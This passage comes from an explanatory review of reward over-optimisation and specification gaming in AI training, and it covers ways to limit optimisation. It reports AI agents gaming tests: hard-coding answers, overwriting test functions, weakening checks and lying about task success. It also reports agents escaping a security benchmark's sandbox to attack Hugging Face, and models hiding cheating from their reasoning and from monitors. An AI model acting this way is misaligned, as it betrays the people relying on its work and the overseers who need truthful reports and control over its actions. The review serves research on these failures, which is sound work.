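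Over-optimisation also occurs in direct alignment methods, which train the language model directly on preference comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits these methods well, with GPT-4's judgements standing in for the true score.

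### When the truth is itself a model

The main weakness of these experiments is that the gold score is also a proxy. Gao and colleagues measured the gap between a small reward model and a large one, not between a reward model and what people want. They say this leaves out a second source of over-optimisation, the mismatch between labels and human intent. For example, raters may choose an answer that only looks right.

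Using a gold reward model in place of human judgement probably makes over-optimisation look smaller than it is. The gold and proxy models shared an architecture, and if both overrate the same kind of answer, the error looks like real quality in the results. Aouad and colleagues reduced the overlap by using gold and proxy models from different model families, but two language models can still make the same errors.

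Simulations avoid this difficulty because the researcher writes both reward functions and can calculate the true one exactly.

### More capable agents and sudden shifts

Pan and colleagues used four simulations: road traffic, a city's response to COVID, insulin dosing for diabetes, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine faulty proxies and trained neural networks of very different sizes on each. In five of the nine, larger networks got less true reward. In four of those five, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network passed a certain size, because the larger networks had found a different strategy, such as blocking the motorway on-ramp.

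In the COVID simulation, the true reward balanced health, the economy and political cost, but the proxy left out political cost. Larger networks imposed restrictions earlier, before the public could see much illness. This kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low, so it scored very well on the proxy. It scored worse on the true reward, because strict rules are unpopular when little illness is visible.

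Other kinds of capability mattered besides network size. In the traffic simulation, giving the agent finer control of its acceleration lowered the true reward but left the proxy score about the same. More COVID testing, which gave the agent better information, had a similar but slight effect. In Riverraid, longer training first raised and then lowered the true reward, even though the same proxy had caused no trouble as networks grew.

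A positive correlation between proxy and true reward gave little protection against reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured this correlation early in training and at the highest proxy score, and in most cases of reward hacking it was positive at both points.

Pan and colleagues chose the nine proxies by hand, so the five failures can't be used to estimate how often proxies fail in general. Whether some of the five count as failures also depends on what one takes to be the true reward. In the diabetes simulation, larger networks lowered the patient's risk but used more insulin, which is a failure only for a patient who would rather save money than reduce that risk.

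Gao and colleagues compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found that the larger one did not over-optimise more. The two models' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Pan and colleagues' results may differ because they trained their networks from scratch, so a small network may have been unable to carry out the harmful strategy. Even a small pretrained language model, by contrast, can write a long or flattering answer.

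### Sliding along the edge of what is possible

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often over-optimisation occurs across many small artificial worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. For each world, they drew a true reward at random and blended it with another random reward to make proxies of varying accuracy.

One way to measure over-optimisation is to scale each reward so that the worst policy gets 0 and the best gets 1, then calculate the *normalised drop height*. This is the highest true reward reached at any level of optimisation, minus the true reward at full optimisation. A drop of 0.3 means that the true reward fell from its peak by 30% of the range between worst and best. In one study of about 30,000 cases, some drop occurred in 19.3%. That figure includes even tiny drops and depends on how the researchers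 generated the rewards, so it should not be applied to real training.

Their explanation of the drops applies more widely. Like Skalse and colleagues in their proof about unhackable rewards, they represent a policy as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts (how often it takes each action in each state). They represent a reward function as the direction in which total reward rises fastest. The points for all possible policies form a solid with flat faces.

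An optimiser that starts inside the solid moves straight in the proxy's direction. If this direction is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, the true reward rises too. When the optimiser reaches a face, it can't continue in that direction, so it moves along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

For example, a cleaning robot might have nine hours a day to work. A quick sweep of a room takes one hour and a thorough clean takes two. People value only thorough cleans, but the proxy counts every room the robot has swept or cleaned.

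| | Quick sweeps | Thorough cleans | Proxy | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hours run out | 3 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |

While the robot has spare time, the fastest way to raise the proxy is to do more of both jobs. Once the hours run out, it can raise the proxy further only by replacing each thorough clean with two sweeps. As in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the damage starts when resources run out. Dividing the drop height of 3 by the best possible true reward of 4.5 gives a normalised drop height of 0.67. Neither reward function changed, and no score was extrapolated.

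The outcome can depend on a very small change in the proxy. If the proxy counted a thorough clean as slightly more than two sweeps, the robot would shift toward thorough cleans instead and end up doing 4.5 a day, the best possible result, whereas at slightly less than two it would end up doing none.

In a realistic world the solid has many faces. The path turns each time it reaches a new one, and any turn could start to lower true reward. This explains why stronger optimisation makes a drop more likely, and why a smaller angle between the two rewards makes it less likely.

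### Answers that a program can check

Developers now often train reasoning models by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which uses tasks where a program can check the result, such as maths problems with known answers or code with tests. Many people expected these rewards to be hard to exploit because the program checks the result directly, without a reward model.

The checkers also make errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of checkers. Four versions of widely used maths checkers accepted between 54% and 95% of correct answers rewritten in a mathematically equivalent form. In 28.5% of tasks sampled from a software-repair benchmark, an attacker found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be wrong.

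What these errors do to training depends less on how common they are than on whether the model can learn to cause them. Suppose a checker accepts a fraction *f* of wrong answers and rejects a fraction *g* of right ones, purely at random. A wrong answer then earns *f* on average and a right one earns 1 − *g*. The difference is

*J* = 1 − *f* − *g*.

*J* is the rate at which the checker accepts right answers minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. As long as *J* is positive, right answers still earn more on average, and the checker's errors mostly just slow learning down. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers *J* to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a maths test, compared with 75.9% when every reward was correct. However, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when researchers reversed 30%.

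An error that the model can trigger does far more damage. When a checker for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers containing the word "python", accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. When it accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it did not add enough reward. The damage depended on how often the model already produced the trigger and how much reward it gained by doing so.

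Some of these collapses were as abrupt as the shifts Pan and colleagues saw. In one experiment with a language model as the judge, five of ten training runs collapsed, mostly into giving empty answers, and the behaviour became established within about 170 steps.

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) describes a subtler case in which models had to find a rule such as "trains carrying red cars go east", but the checker tested only whether the output classified the given trains correctly. Models trained with verifiable rewards, including GPT-5, often listed the answer for each train instead of stating a rule. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, which were not trained this way, did not. A controlled experiment supports the view that the weak checker caused the shortcut, since training with that checker produced it and training with a stricter one removed it.

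For some tasks, a program can compute the true score, so no gold model is needed to estimate it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar V (2026) had a model give reasons for access-control decisions, under rules simple enough for a program to list every minimal set of sufficient reasons. One deliberately weakened checker tested only whether the stated reasons were sufficient, and the model learned to pad its list. Its proxy score ended at 0.940, while the true faithfulness of its reasons fell from 0.731 to 0.667. The drop is modest and comes from only 96 test cases, but it cannot be due to a faulty gold model.

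Over-optimisation may go undetected without a score that is independent of the proxy reward. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) works out when a checker's reward rises while correctness falls, and shows that developers generally need a separate check of correctness to detect this, because what they observe during ordinary training is not enough.

Benchmark scores are not always reliable. In one study discussed in Gupta and Joshi's survey, training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on completely random rewards raised its score on a maths benchmark by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark. The result matters because 44 of the 46 training studies in the survey used a Qwen model.

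### Rubrics

Medical advice and scientific explanations have no single correct answer to check against, so developers increasingly write a rubric for each prompt, a weighted list of things a good answer should do. A language model then judges which items an answer satisfies.

Training on rubrics, like training on reward models, can make the true score rise and then fall. In an experiment in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the true score on difficult medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and had fallen by step 600, while the proxy score climbed to 72%.

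In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate two causes of reward hacking. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave something out. To measure the judge's errors, they took the rubric items for which a model had just begun to receive credit and calculated the share that three stronger models all rejected. With a weak judge and medical questions, that share rose from 39% to 65% during training. The pattern was much the same for models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, which agrees better with Gao and colleagues' result on size than with Pan and colleagues'. With a strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%.

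Many of the weak judge's errors were simple, such as giving full credit to an answer that met only one of two requirements. *MetaRubric* (2026) reports judges giving credit for content that was missing altogether.

A stronger judge did not solve the second problem. After training with the strong judge, the panel preferred the new model's answers on 85.8% of medical prompts when it applied the rubric, but preferred the original model's on 78.4% when it judged overall quality without one. The new answers were more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. The rubrics largely left out conciseness, and about 90% of their weight went to things an answer should contain, with less than 9% for errors or faults it should avoid.

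The panel is again made up of language models, which may share preferences that people don't have. People often suspect such judges of a general bias towards long answers, but that bias would have favoured the new model here.

### A legal model that stopped answering

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained the language model Qwen3-8B on a deliberately superficial proxy for legal skill, which rewarded citations, legal jargon and length but ignored whether the answer was right. They then tested the model on 320 yes-or-no legal questions.

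| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Gave an answer in the required form | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Correct when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell entirely because the model more often gave no answer. When it did answer, it appeared to be more accurate, but this is based on about 35 cases, and in a smaller test its accuracy when it answered fell.

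Sahoo and Shenk describe this as learning not to commit, and argue that a model that never answers is optimal under the proxy. But the proxy gives a long text the same score with or without a final "yes" or "no", so it doesn't directly reward leaving the answer out. A more mundane explanation is the length limit. The model could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments), the instructions asked for the answer at the end, and the proxy rewarded length even beyond the limit. By the end of training the average text was exactly 256 tokens long, so many answers may have been cut off. Sahoo and Shenk acknowledge that they can't separate the two explanations without testing the trained model under a higher limit. They also trained only one model, in a single run.

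Either way, the model got better at something the proxy measured by getting worse at something it didn't. Gao and colleagues' curves show an initial improvement, but here accuracy was already falling in the first tenth of training. Before training, answers that looked more lawyerly were, if anything, slightly less likely to be correct, so the proxy had no useful correlation with accuracy to begin with. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan's definition of reward hacking requires such a correlation at the start, so this result would probably not count.

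## Specification gaming by AI systems

Researchers often study over-optimisation with proxies built to fail. Developers also run into unplanned gaps, and people have been collecting these cases for about a decade. The early cases come from games and simulated robots, while most recent ones involve coding agents, language models that can edit files and run programs. At least one recent case caused damage at another company.

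### The boat race and other early cases

In 2016 OpenAI described an agent that played *Coast Runners*, a boat-racing computer game. The agent's designers wanted it to finish the race as quickly as possible, but it also earned points for hitting green blocks along the track. The agent learned to go in circles, hitting the same blocks repeatedly, instead of finishing the course.

Krakovna and colleagues trace this failure to *reward shaping*, which means giving an agent some reward on the way to its goal so that it can learn before it first succeeds. Shaping can change which behaviour earns the most reward, unless the extra rewards are *potential-based*. The designer makes them potential-based by assigning each state *s* a value Φ(*s*) and rewarding a move from *s* to *s*′ with Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*), ignoring any discounting of later rewards. If Φ is the distance along the course, the boat gains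 points by moving forward and loses the same number by moving back, so a full circle earns nothing.

The green blocks gave points on every hit, with no penalty for going back to them. Suppose that finishing earned 1,000 points once, while each five-second circle earned 30. After less than three minutes, circling would have earned more than finishing, and the gap would be larger in a longer game.

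By 2020 Krakovna and colleagues had collected around 60 examples of specification gaming. Three of them show how different the missing element can be.

| System | Intended goal | Proxy | What the proxy left out | What the system did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat-racing agent | Finish the race quickly | Points for hitting blocks on the way | Progress towards the finish | Circled and hit the same blocks |
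| Robot arm | Put a red block on top of a blue one | Height of the red block's bottom face | Which way up the block was, and what it rested on | Flipped the red block over |
| Simulated hand | Grasp an object | A human evaluator's approval | Anything the camera could not show | Hovered between the camera and the object |

In the grasping task, a person compared videos of attempts, and a reward model learned from those judgements. People can often recognise success they cannot define in a formula, but this evaluator saw the scene from only one angle.

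In another entry, a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to walk used a bug in the simulator to hook its legs together and slide along the ground. Krakovna and colleagues argue that such cases matter even though the real world has no simulator bugs, because the underlying fault is an assumption the designers didn't realise they were making. They give the example of a traffic management system whose designers might assume that the routing software has no security holes for a clever agent to find.

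The early agents came across these strategies more or less by accident, and training then reinforced whatever scored well. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a similar accident in a modern chatbot. OpenAI wanted to give ChatGPT a "Nerdy" persona and built a reward model to encourage it. Answers that mentioned goblins and gremlins happened to score higher than similar answers that didn't, and this proxy didn't account for how often readers want to hear about them. The models learned to mention them, OpenAI trained new models on some of the resulting text, and several versions ended up mentioning goblins excessively.

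### Coding agents and their tests

A coding agent's goal is usually a program that works, and the usual proxy is a set of automated tests. Tests check only some of the inputs a program might receive, so an agent asked to write a sorting function can store the right answers for the test cases instead of writing code that sorts. An agent with enough access can also change the test files. Krakovna and colleagues call this kind of interference *reward tampering*. Designers commonly assume that an agent cannot affect the specification of its own task, which is true in a sealed simulator but not on a machine where the agent can rewrite the files.

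In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave models programming problems with tests that could be gamed, and found models hard-coding the answers to test cases. A language model acting as a judge was highly effective at detecting this in clear cases, while extra hidden tests improved detection very little. One problem with hidden tests is that honest mistakes also fail them.

Models can learn specification gaming from ordinary training. *Steering RL Training* describes an experiment that rewarded Qwen3-4B, a small language model, for solving programming problems but left it able to overwrite the function that ran the tests. Without being instructed to, the model learned to overwrite the function within about 80 to 100 training steps in every run, and it then did so in 79% of evaluation cases.

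Other researchers found it much harder to get the same family of models to cheat. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes an environment with about 750 coding problems and 26 types of exploit, in which reinforcement learning produced less cheating than the researchers expected. They suspect that Qwen 3 models do not readily generalise cheating from one coding problem to another. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models generalised it much more easily in fine-tuning experiments. One exploit that works on every problem is presumably also easier to learn than 26 that each work on only some. Neither result supports a general claim about how quickly reinforcement learning teaches models to cheat.

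Some benchmarks measure how fast a program runs. The goal is software that does the same job in less time, but a model can also cut the running time by doing less of the job. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports that about 30% of recent models' solutions on one such benchmark were reward hacks. Correctness tests caught many of these, but not all. The 30% figure relies on another language model, GPT-5, which judged each solution several times. People checked hundreds of the hacks it flagged.

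Looking up the answer is a more doubtful case. Rogero cites an audit by Cursor, a company that makes coding tools, of 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a software-repair benchmark. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful attempts as having retrieved a known fix instead of working one out. An employer who wanted the software repaired might be happy with that, but it invalidates the result as a measure of the model's skill. Whether looking up the fix counts as gaming therefore depends only on the intended goal. OpenAI has the same difficulty in training, because developers often want an intelligent agent to find hidden shortcuts.

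AI agents also cheat outside benchmarks, where a user who relies on the agent's own account of its work has no test score that might raise suspicion. According to Rogero, the research group Transluce examined records of real coding sessions for cases where the agent lied about whether a task had succeeded or weakened the checks on its work. It found high rates of both, and rated nearly 2% of the sessions as flagrant or highly consequential.

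### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a security benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. Each task gives the model a program with a flaw, and the model has to exploit the flaw to retrieve a hidden string called a flag. The goal was to find out whether a model could discover and exploit the flaw itself. The proxy was a score for returning the right flag. OpenAI's version of the score did not depend on how the model obtained the flag or whether it stayed inside its isolated test environment.

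The models got out of it, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. No person directed them to do this. An unreleased research model was responsible for most of it, and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part.

OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes the agents as trying to find solutions online. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research, which OpenAI had asked to examine the key week, gave a different account of the motive (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). In their account, the agents already had an illegitimate way to produce the flag for any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that it would not reject flags obtained that way.

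OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) largely supports this. The published version of ExploitGym, which some agents had read about, checks both the flag and the method, but OpenAI's internal version checked only the flag. Agents that had held a correct flag for days continued the intrusion to satisfy a method check that did not exist, which did not improve their scores.

Submitting a flag without solving the task exploited a real gap in the score, but the agents attacked Hugging Face because of a mistaken belief about how they were scored. Someone studying the scoring code would therefore not have predicted the attack. A system that reasons about how people will grade it can do harm in pursuit of a proxy that nobody gave it.

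### Why OpenAI's models went so far

OpenAI's analysis of the causes starts with the 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks that none of its models had ever answered correctly. The benchmark's creators had suspected that some tasks were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. The agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

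An agent loses little by following the rules when a task has an honest solution. If there is no such solution, or the agent can't find it, the agent can pass only by breaking the rules. Stopping and reporting failure earned no credit, and OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up.

OpenAI also let some of the agents reason for far longer than it does in its products, because it wanted to measure their maximum ability. The longer a model worked, the more likely it was to explore its environment and join in the unauthorised activity. The effects of task difficulty and time are hard to separate, because a model that cannot solve a task keeps working on it.

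Training had already rewarded agents for using means that their tasks did not permit. In one training task, OpenAI asked an agent to recreate a software library without access to the original. The agent gained access anyway, copied the original into its submission and received a high reward. In another, the agent had to publish a post with a particular timestamp, but the interface could not set one. The agent took control of the machine it was working on, changed the machine's time and again received a reward. In both cases the goal included staying within the permitted means, but the reward depended only on the result.

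OpenAI reviewed the written reasoning its models had produced in training and found that such cheating had become more common during the runs that led to the research model. It says this *may* have contributed to the behaviour in July. A rising rate in training followed by an intrusion does not prove that one led to the other, but the mechanism is the same as in the 2016 boat example, where training strengthened whatever scored well. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but any it has not detected remain.

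The test conditions also mattered. OpenAI later measured how often a model attacks out-of-bounds infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. In preliminary experiments, the rate could fall by more than 99% when the model ran with the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI uses in its products. The instructions in the July tests are therefore important evidence, but Forlini points out that OpenAI has not published the prompt it gave the agents.

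Wiener warned in 1960 that a machine is dangerous when people cannot step in before it has finished. That condition held in this case because OpenAI recognised the intrusion into Hugging Face only after it had ended. The intrusion took place between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day. Some of its staff had noticed earlier warning signs, but the people in charge of the response had not understood them.

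### How often current models cheat

On 1 December 2026 Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests AI systems for safety and security, launched a public tracker that includes a benchmark for reward hacking. It measures how often a model exploits weaknesses in its objective or in the way it will be assessed. Across 25 scenarios, as iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports, the rates were:

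| Model | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places. Open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. Gemini 3.8 Flash is one of Google's smaller, faster models, so its rate is a poor guide to Gemini 4's.

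Even the low rates matter. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that the rate should be very close to 0%, because agents get chances to cheat many times a day. If each chance were independent, a model with a rate of 0.8% would have a 55% probability of cheating at least once in 100 chances, and a model with a rate of 4.1% would have a probability of more than 98%. Gray Swan is also concerned that habitual cheating on small tasks points to worse conduct when the stakes are higher.

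With only 25 scenarios, the figures depend heavily on which ones Gray Swan chose. If the scenarios count equally, a model that always cheated in one of them and never in the other 24 would score 4%, close to the rate for the two Claude models. Running each scenario many times makes the average for those 25 more precise, but it does not make up for situations that the set leaves out. The choice of scenarios might explain the difference between 0.8% and 4.1%, but the difference between 4% and 50% is far too large for that.

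The rate also counts skipping a tedious check the same as attacking a server. The everyday chances to cheat that Gray Swan focuses on differ from the conditions of July 2026, when agents spent days on tasks that may have had no solution. A low rate on this benchmark is therefore good evidence about ordinary work but much weaker evidence about long tasks that may be impossible.

Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations itself and keeps full control of the findings, but it also has commercial ties to companies it ranks. Gray Swan's *Latest News* lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the users of its platform, and PulseAugur's *Gray Swan tackles AI security risks with advanced red teaming tools* describes its co-founder Zico Kolter as a member of OpenAI's board. These ties are a good reason to want a second benchmark from somebody else, though they do not show that the ranking is wrong,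 and the company publishes its results for others to examine.

An independent test from earlier in 2026 had more worrying results, though it covered older models. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers security tasks in which each model had to find a flag within stated rules. All the models tried to cheat at least some of the time. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that there were five models and that the rate for GPT-5.4 was 14.1%. AISI treats its rates as lower bounds because the language model that searched the records for cheating may have missed some.

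### Ability and tendency

More capable systems can exploit gaps in a proxy objective that weaker ones cannot, as Pan and colleagues' larger traffic controllers did. However, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, which are among the most capable language models available, have some of the lowest cheating rates on Gray Swan's benchmark.

The explanation is that a rate of gaming mixes several things together. As a rough model, suppose that an agent considers cheating only when it is stuck. Let *h* be the share of tasks on which it gets stuck, *a* the probability that it then finds a gap it could exploit, and *t* the probability that it exploits a gap it has found. The rate is

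*h* × *a* × *t*.

Here *a* stands for ability and *t* for tendency. The numbers in the table are invented, and the two models have the same tendency.

| | Gets stuck (*h*) | Finds a gap (*a*) | Exploits it (*t*) | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, ordinary tasks | 60% | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Stronger model, ordinary tasks | 10% | 90% | 50% | 4.5% |
| Weaker model, very hard tasks | 95% | 20% | 50% | 9.5% |
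| Stronger model, very hard tasks | 80% | 90% | 50% | 36% |

The stronger model cheats less than the weaker one on ordinary tasks, because it can usually solve them honestly, but almost four times as often on very hard tasks. As models improve, they will therefore tend to look more honest on a benchmark of fixed difficulty, even if their tendency to cheat does not change. This explanation is too simple for cases like the 63% of repairs that Cursor's audit attributed to looking up the fix, since some of those agents might have been able to solve the task honestly.

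Some evidence supports the pattern in the last two rows. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models on tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step, and measured cheating rates from 0% to 13.9%. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks did so more often on harder versions. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* suggests that the training that companies give their models suppresses cheating only while the models can still find an honest solution. OpenAI's finding about the 198 unsolved tasks fits this explanation well.

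Comparisons between stronger and weaker models give mixed results. Rogero mentions ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more on it, with Claude models as the exception. Cursor also found more cheating in more capable models, except for the GPT series. On SpecBench, which tests long coding projects, more capable models cheated less.

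The exceptions cluster by developer, which suggests that training has a large effect on tendency. AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests, which showed no clear trend with capability. The clearest evidence that tendency can change without a change in capability is OpenAI's experiment with its product instructions. The model's weights were the same in both conditions, so its skill at attacking computer systems was presumably much the same, yet the rate of attacks could fall by a factor of more than 100.

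A low tendency to cheat achieved through instructions or training can also fail to carry over to other settings. According to Rogero, METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one early set of tasks, and that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested on its standard suite of software tasks. GPT-6 Astra followed less than two months after Sol. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* argues that OpenAI probably trained the two models in similar ways, and would have had to correct serious failures in a very short time. This argument relies on a guess about the training. Gray Swan's 0.8% figure for a later version of Astra is direct evidence against it, but only for the kinds of task in the benchmark.

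More troubling, some models may have become better at cheating without leaving traces. *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's documentation for its Astra model, stresses that the model can keep incriminating material out of its written reasoning and evade internal monitors in tests of sabotage. Researchers can count only the cheating they detect, so this ability makes a low measured rate weaker evidence that a model rarely cheats, though it does not show that Astra hides cheating in ordinary work.

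Reading a model's reasoning does not reveal every case of cheating. In Thaman's experiments, the written reasoning explicitly justified the cheating in 72% of cheating episodes, but not in the other 28%. AISI found that models often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time.

Even if models cheat at a constant rate, their cheating can become more dangerous as they become more capable, because they have more harmful ways to cheat. In one case, AISI misconfigured a security task, making it impossible to solve. The model tried to get into AISI's evaluation systems over the open internet, which set off a security alert. It did no damage, but AISI believes the attempt could have succeeded against less secure systems.

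## Limiting how hard the objective is pursued

A flawed proxy does little harm if nothing optimises it very hard. Developers who cannot find every gap in an objective can leave it unchanged and restrain the optimiser. This reduces performance somewhat, and the available guarantees require advance knowledge, such as which behaviour is safe or how wrong the proxy could be.

### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer, an agent that picks at random among good actions instead of taking the one with the highest score. It needs a trusted *baseline*, a probability distribution over actions, such as how likely a person would be to take each one. The quantilizer ranks the actions by proxy score, keeps the top ones that together make up a fraction *q* of the baseline's probability, and draws one of these in proportion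 to their baseline probabilities. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes the quantilizer as a compromise between a human and a maximiser. At *q* = 1 it imitates the baseline, and as *q* shrinks towards zero it becomes a maximiser.

The safety guarantee takes two lines to derive. Let *b*(*a*) be the baseline's probability of action *a*. The quantilizer drops the actions outside the top fraction and divides the probability of the others by *q*, so it never takes an action with a probability above *b*(*a*)/*q*. If *h*(*a*) ≥ 0 is the harm that the proxy fails to count, then

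expected harm ≤ Σ (*b*(*a*)/*q*) × *h*(*a*) = (1/*q*) × the baseline's expected harm.

Suppose a person would take some disastrous action once in a million choices. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes it at most once in 10,000, even if the proxy ranks it above everything else and a maximiser would therefore take it every time.

No other rule offers a better guarantee than quantilization for the same average proxy score. *When to use quantilization* explains why by imagining an adversary who places all the hidden harm on the action whose probability the agent has raised most relative to the baseline. Only a cap on the ratio of the two probabilities protects against this adversary. Under a given cap, the agent gets the highest average proxy score by raising the probabilities of the best-scoring actions to the cap and dropping the rest, which is what a quantilizer does. Subtracting a penalty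 from the score of each action that is unlikely under the baseline works less well, because an agent that maximises the penalised score still tends to settle on a single action. If that action is rare under the baseline, it can be extremely harmful while adding little to the baseline's average harm.

For example, suppose proxy scores under the baseline are spread evenly between 0 and 10, and the baseline's expected hidden harm is 0.05. True utility is the proxy score minus the hidden harm.

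| *q* | Average proxy score | Highest possible expected harm | Guaranteed true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 5 | 0.05 | 4.95 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 | 0.5 | 9 |
| 0.01 | 9.95 | 5 | 4.95 |
| 0.001 | 9.995 | 50 | −40 |

Lowering *q* from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the proxy score by less than half a point but lowers the guarantee by about four points. The best *q* depends on the baseline's hidden harm, which people can only estimate. The cap also applies to brilliant actions. If a person would think of a particular cure for a disease once in a billion attempts, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 would propose it at most once in 10 million.

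A common worry is that an agent that only has to do well enough might build a maximiser to do the job. MIRI points out that a quantilizer will seldom do this if such delegation is very unlikely under its baseline distribution.

### Unsafe baselines and repeated choices

The guarantee is only relative to the baseline. If people take a disastrous action once in 100 choices and the proxy ranks it first, a quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 takes it every time. The method therefore relies on designers to notice people's common mistakes and penalise them in the proxy. *When to use quantilization* argues that this is reasonable, since designers are more likely to forget failures they have never seen than common ones.

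The guarantee also assumes that everything the proxy leaves out is harmful. Suppose people have two habits whose effects nobody has noticed, one very good and one equally bad, so that the average hidden effect is zero. A quantilizer might drop the good habit and keep the bad one. If hidden effects can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation has a guarantee. If no hidden loss can exceed some small known amount, the agent may as well maximise the proxy.

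A more practical problem is that risk accumulates over repeated choices. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster with each choice, the chance of causing at least one over 10,000 choices is about 1%, but for a quantilizer with a one-in-10,000 chance per choice, it is about 63%.

A quantilizer limits harm less effectively when the harm depends on a combination of choices. Suppose a human trader sells heavily on 1% of days, chosen independently, and the market crashes only if someone sells heavily five days in a row. The trader has a 1 in 10 billion chance of doing this in any given week. A quantilizer that chooses afresh each morning with *q* = 0.01 may sell heavily every day, making the crash certain, because each choice can multiply a probability by 100 and five choices can multiply it by 10 billion. Choosing a plan for the whole week at once would limit the increase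 to a factor of 100 again, but the agent could then select from the top 1% only once a week instead of every day.

### KL penalties

The restraint that developers use most is the KL penalty in RLHF. Training maximises

average proxy score − *λ* × KL divergence from the original model,

where *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this formula multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(*û*/*λ*) and then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A smaller *λ* therefore means harder optimisation.

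Gans illustrates the effect with an example of three possible answers to a prompt, in which the rare third answer has the highest reward but the lowest quality.

| Method | Share of the bad third answer | Average quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2% | 0.74 |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 0.1 | 4% | 0.82 |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 0.03 | 7% | 0.86 |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 0.01 | 23% | 0.78 |
| KL penalty, *λ* = 0.002 | 99.9% | 0.40 |
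| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| Quantilizer, *q* = 0.02 | 100% | 0.40 |

Both methods beat the original model at moderate settings but do far worse than it at extreme ones. The developer sees only the rewards, which keep improving even at the settings that produce the worst result.

A KL penalty gives weaker protection against rare disasters than a quantilizer does, because it limits an average instead of capping each action's probability. Suppose the baseline takes a disastrous action once in a million choices. A policy that takes it once in 100 choices, and otherwise behaves like the baseline, has a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.01 has a divergence of 4.6 nats, yet takes the action at most once in 10,000 choices. If the action were a thousand times rarer in the baseline, the quantilizer's limit would also be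 a thousand times lower, but the other policy's divergence would rise only to 0.15 nats. Kwa and colleagues proved that, with heavy-tailed errors in the proxy, even a tiny divergence is compatible with an enormous proxy score and no real improvement.

### Goldilocks' law

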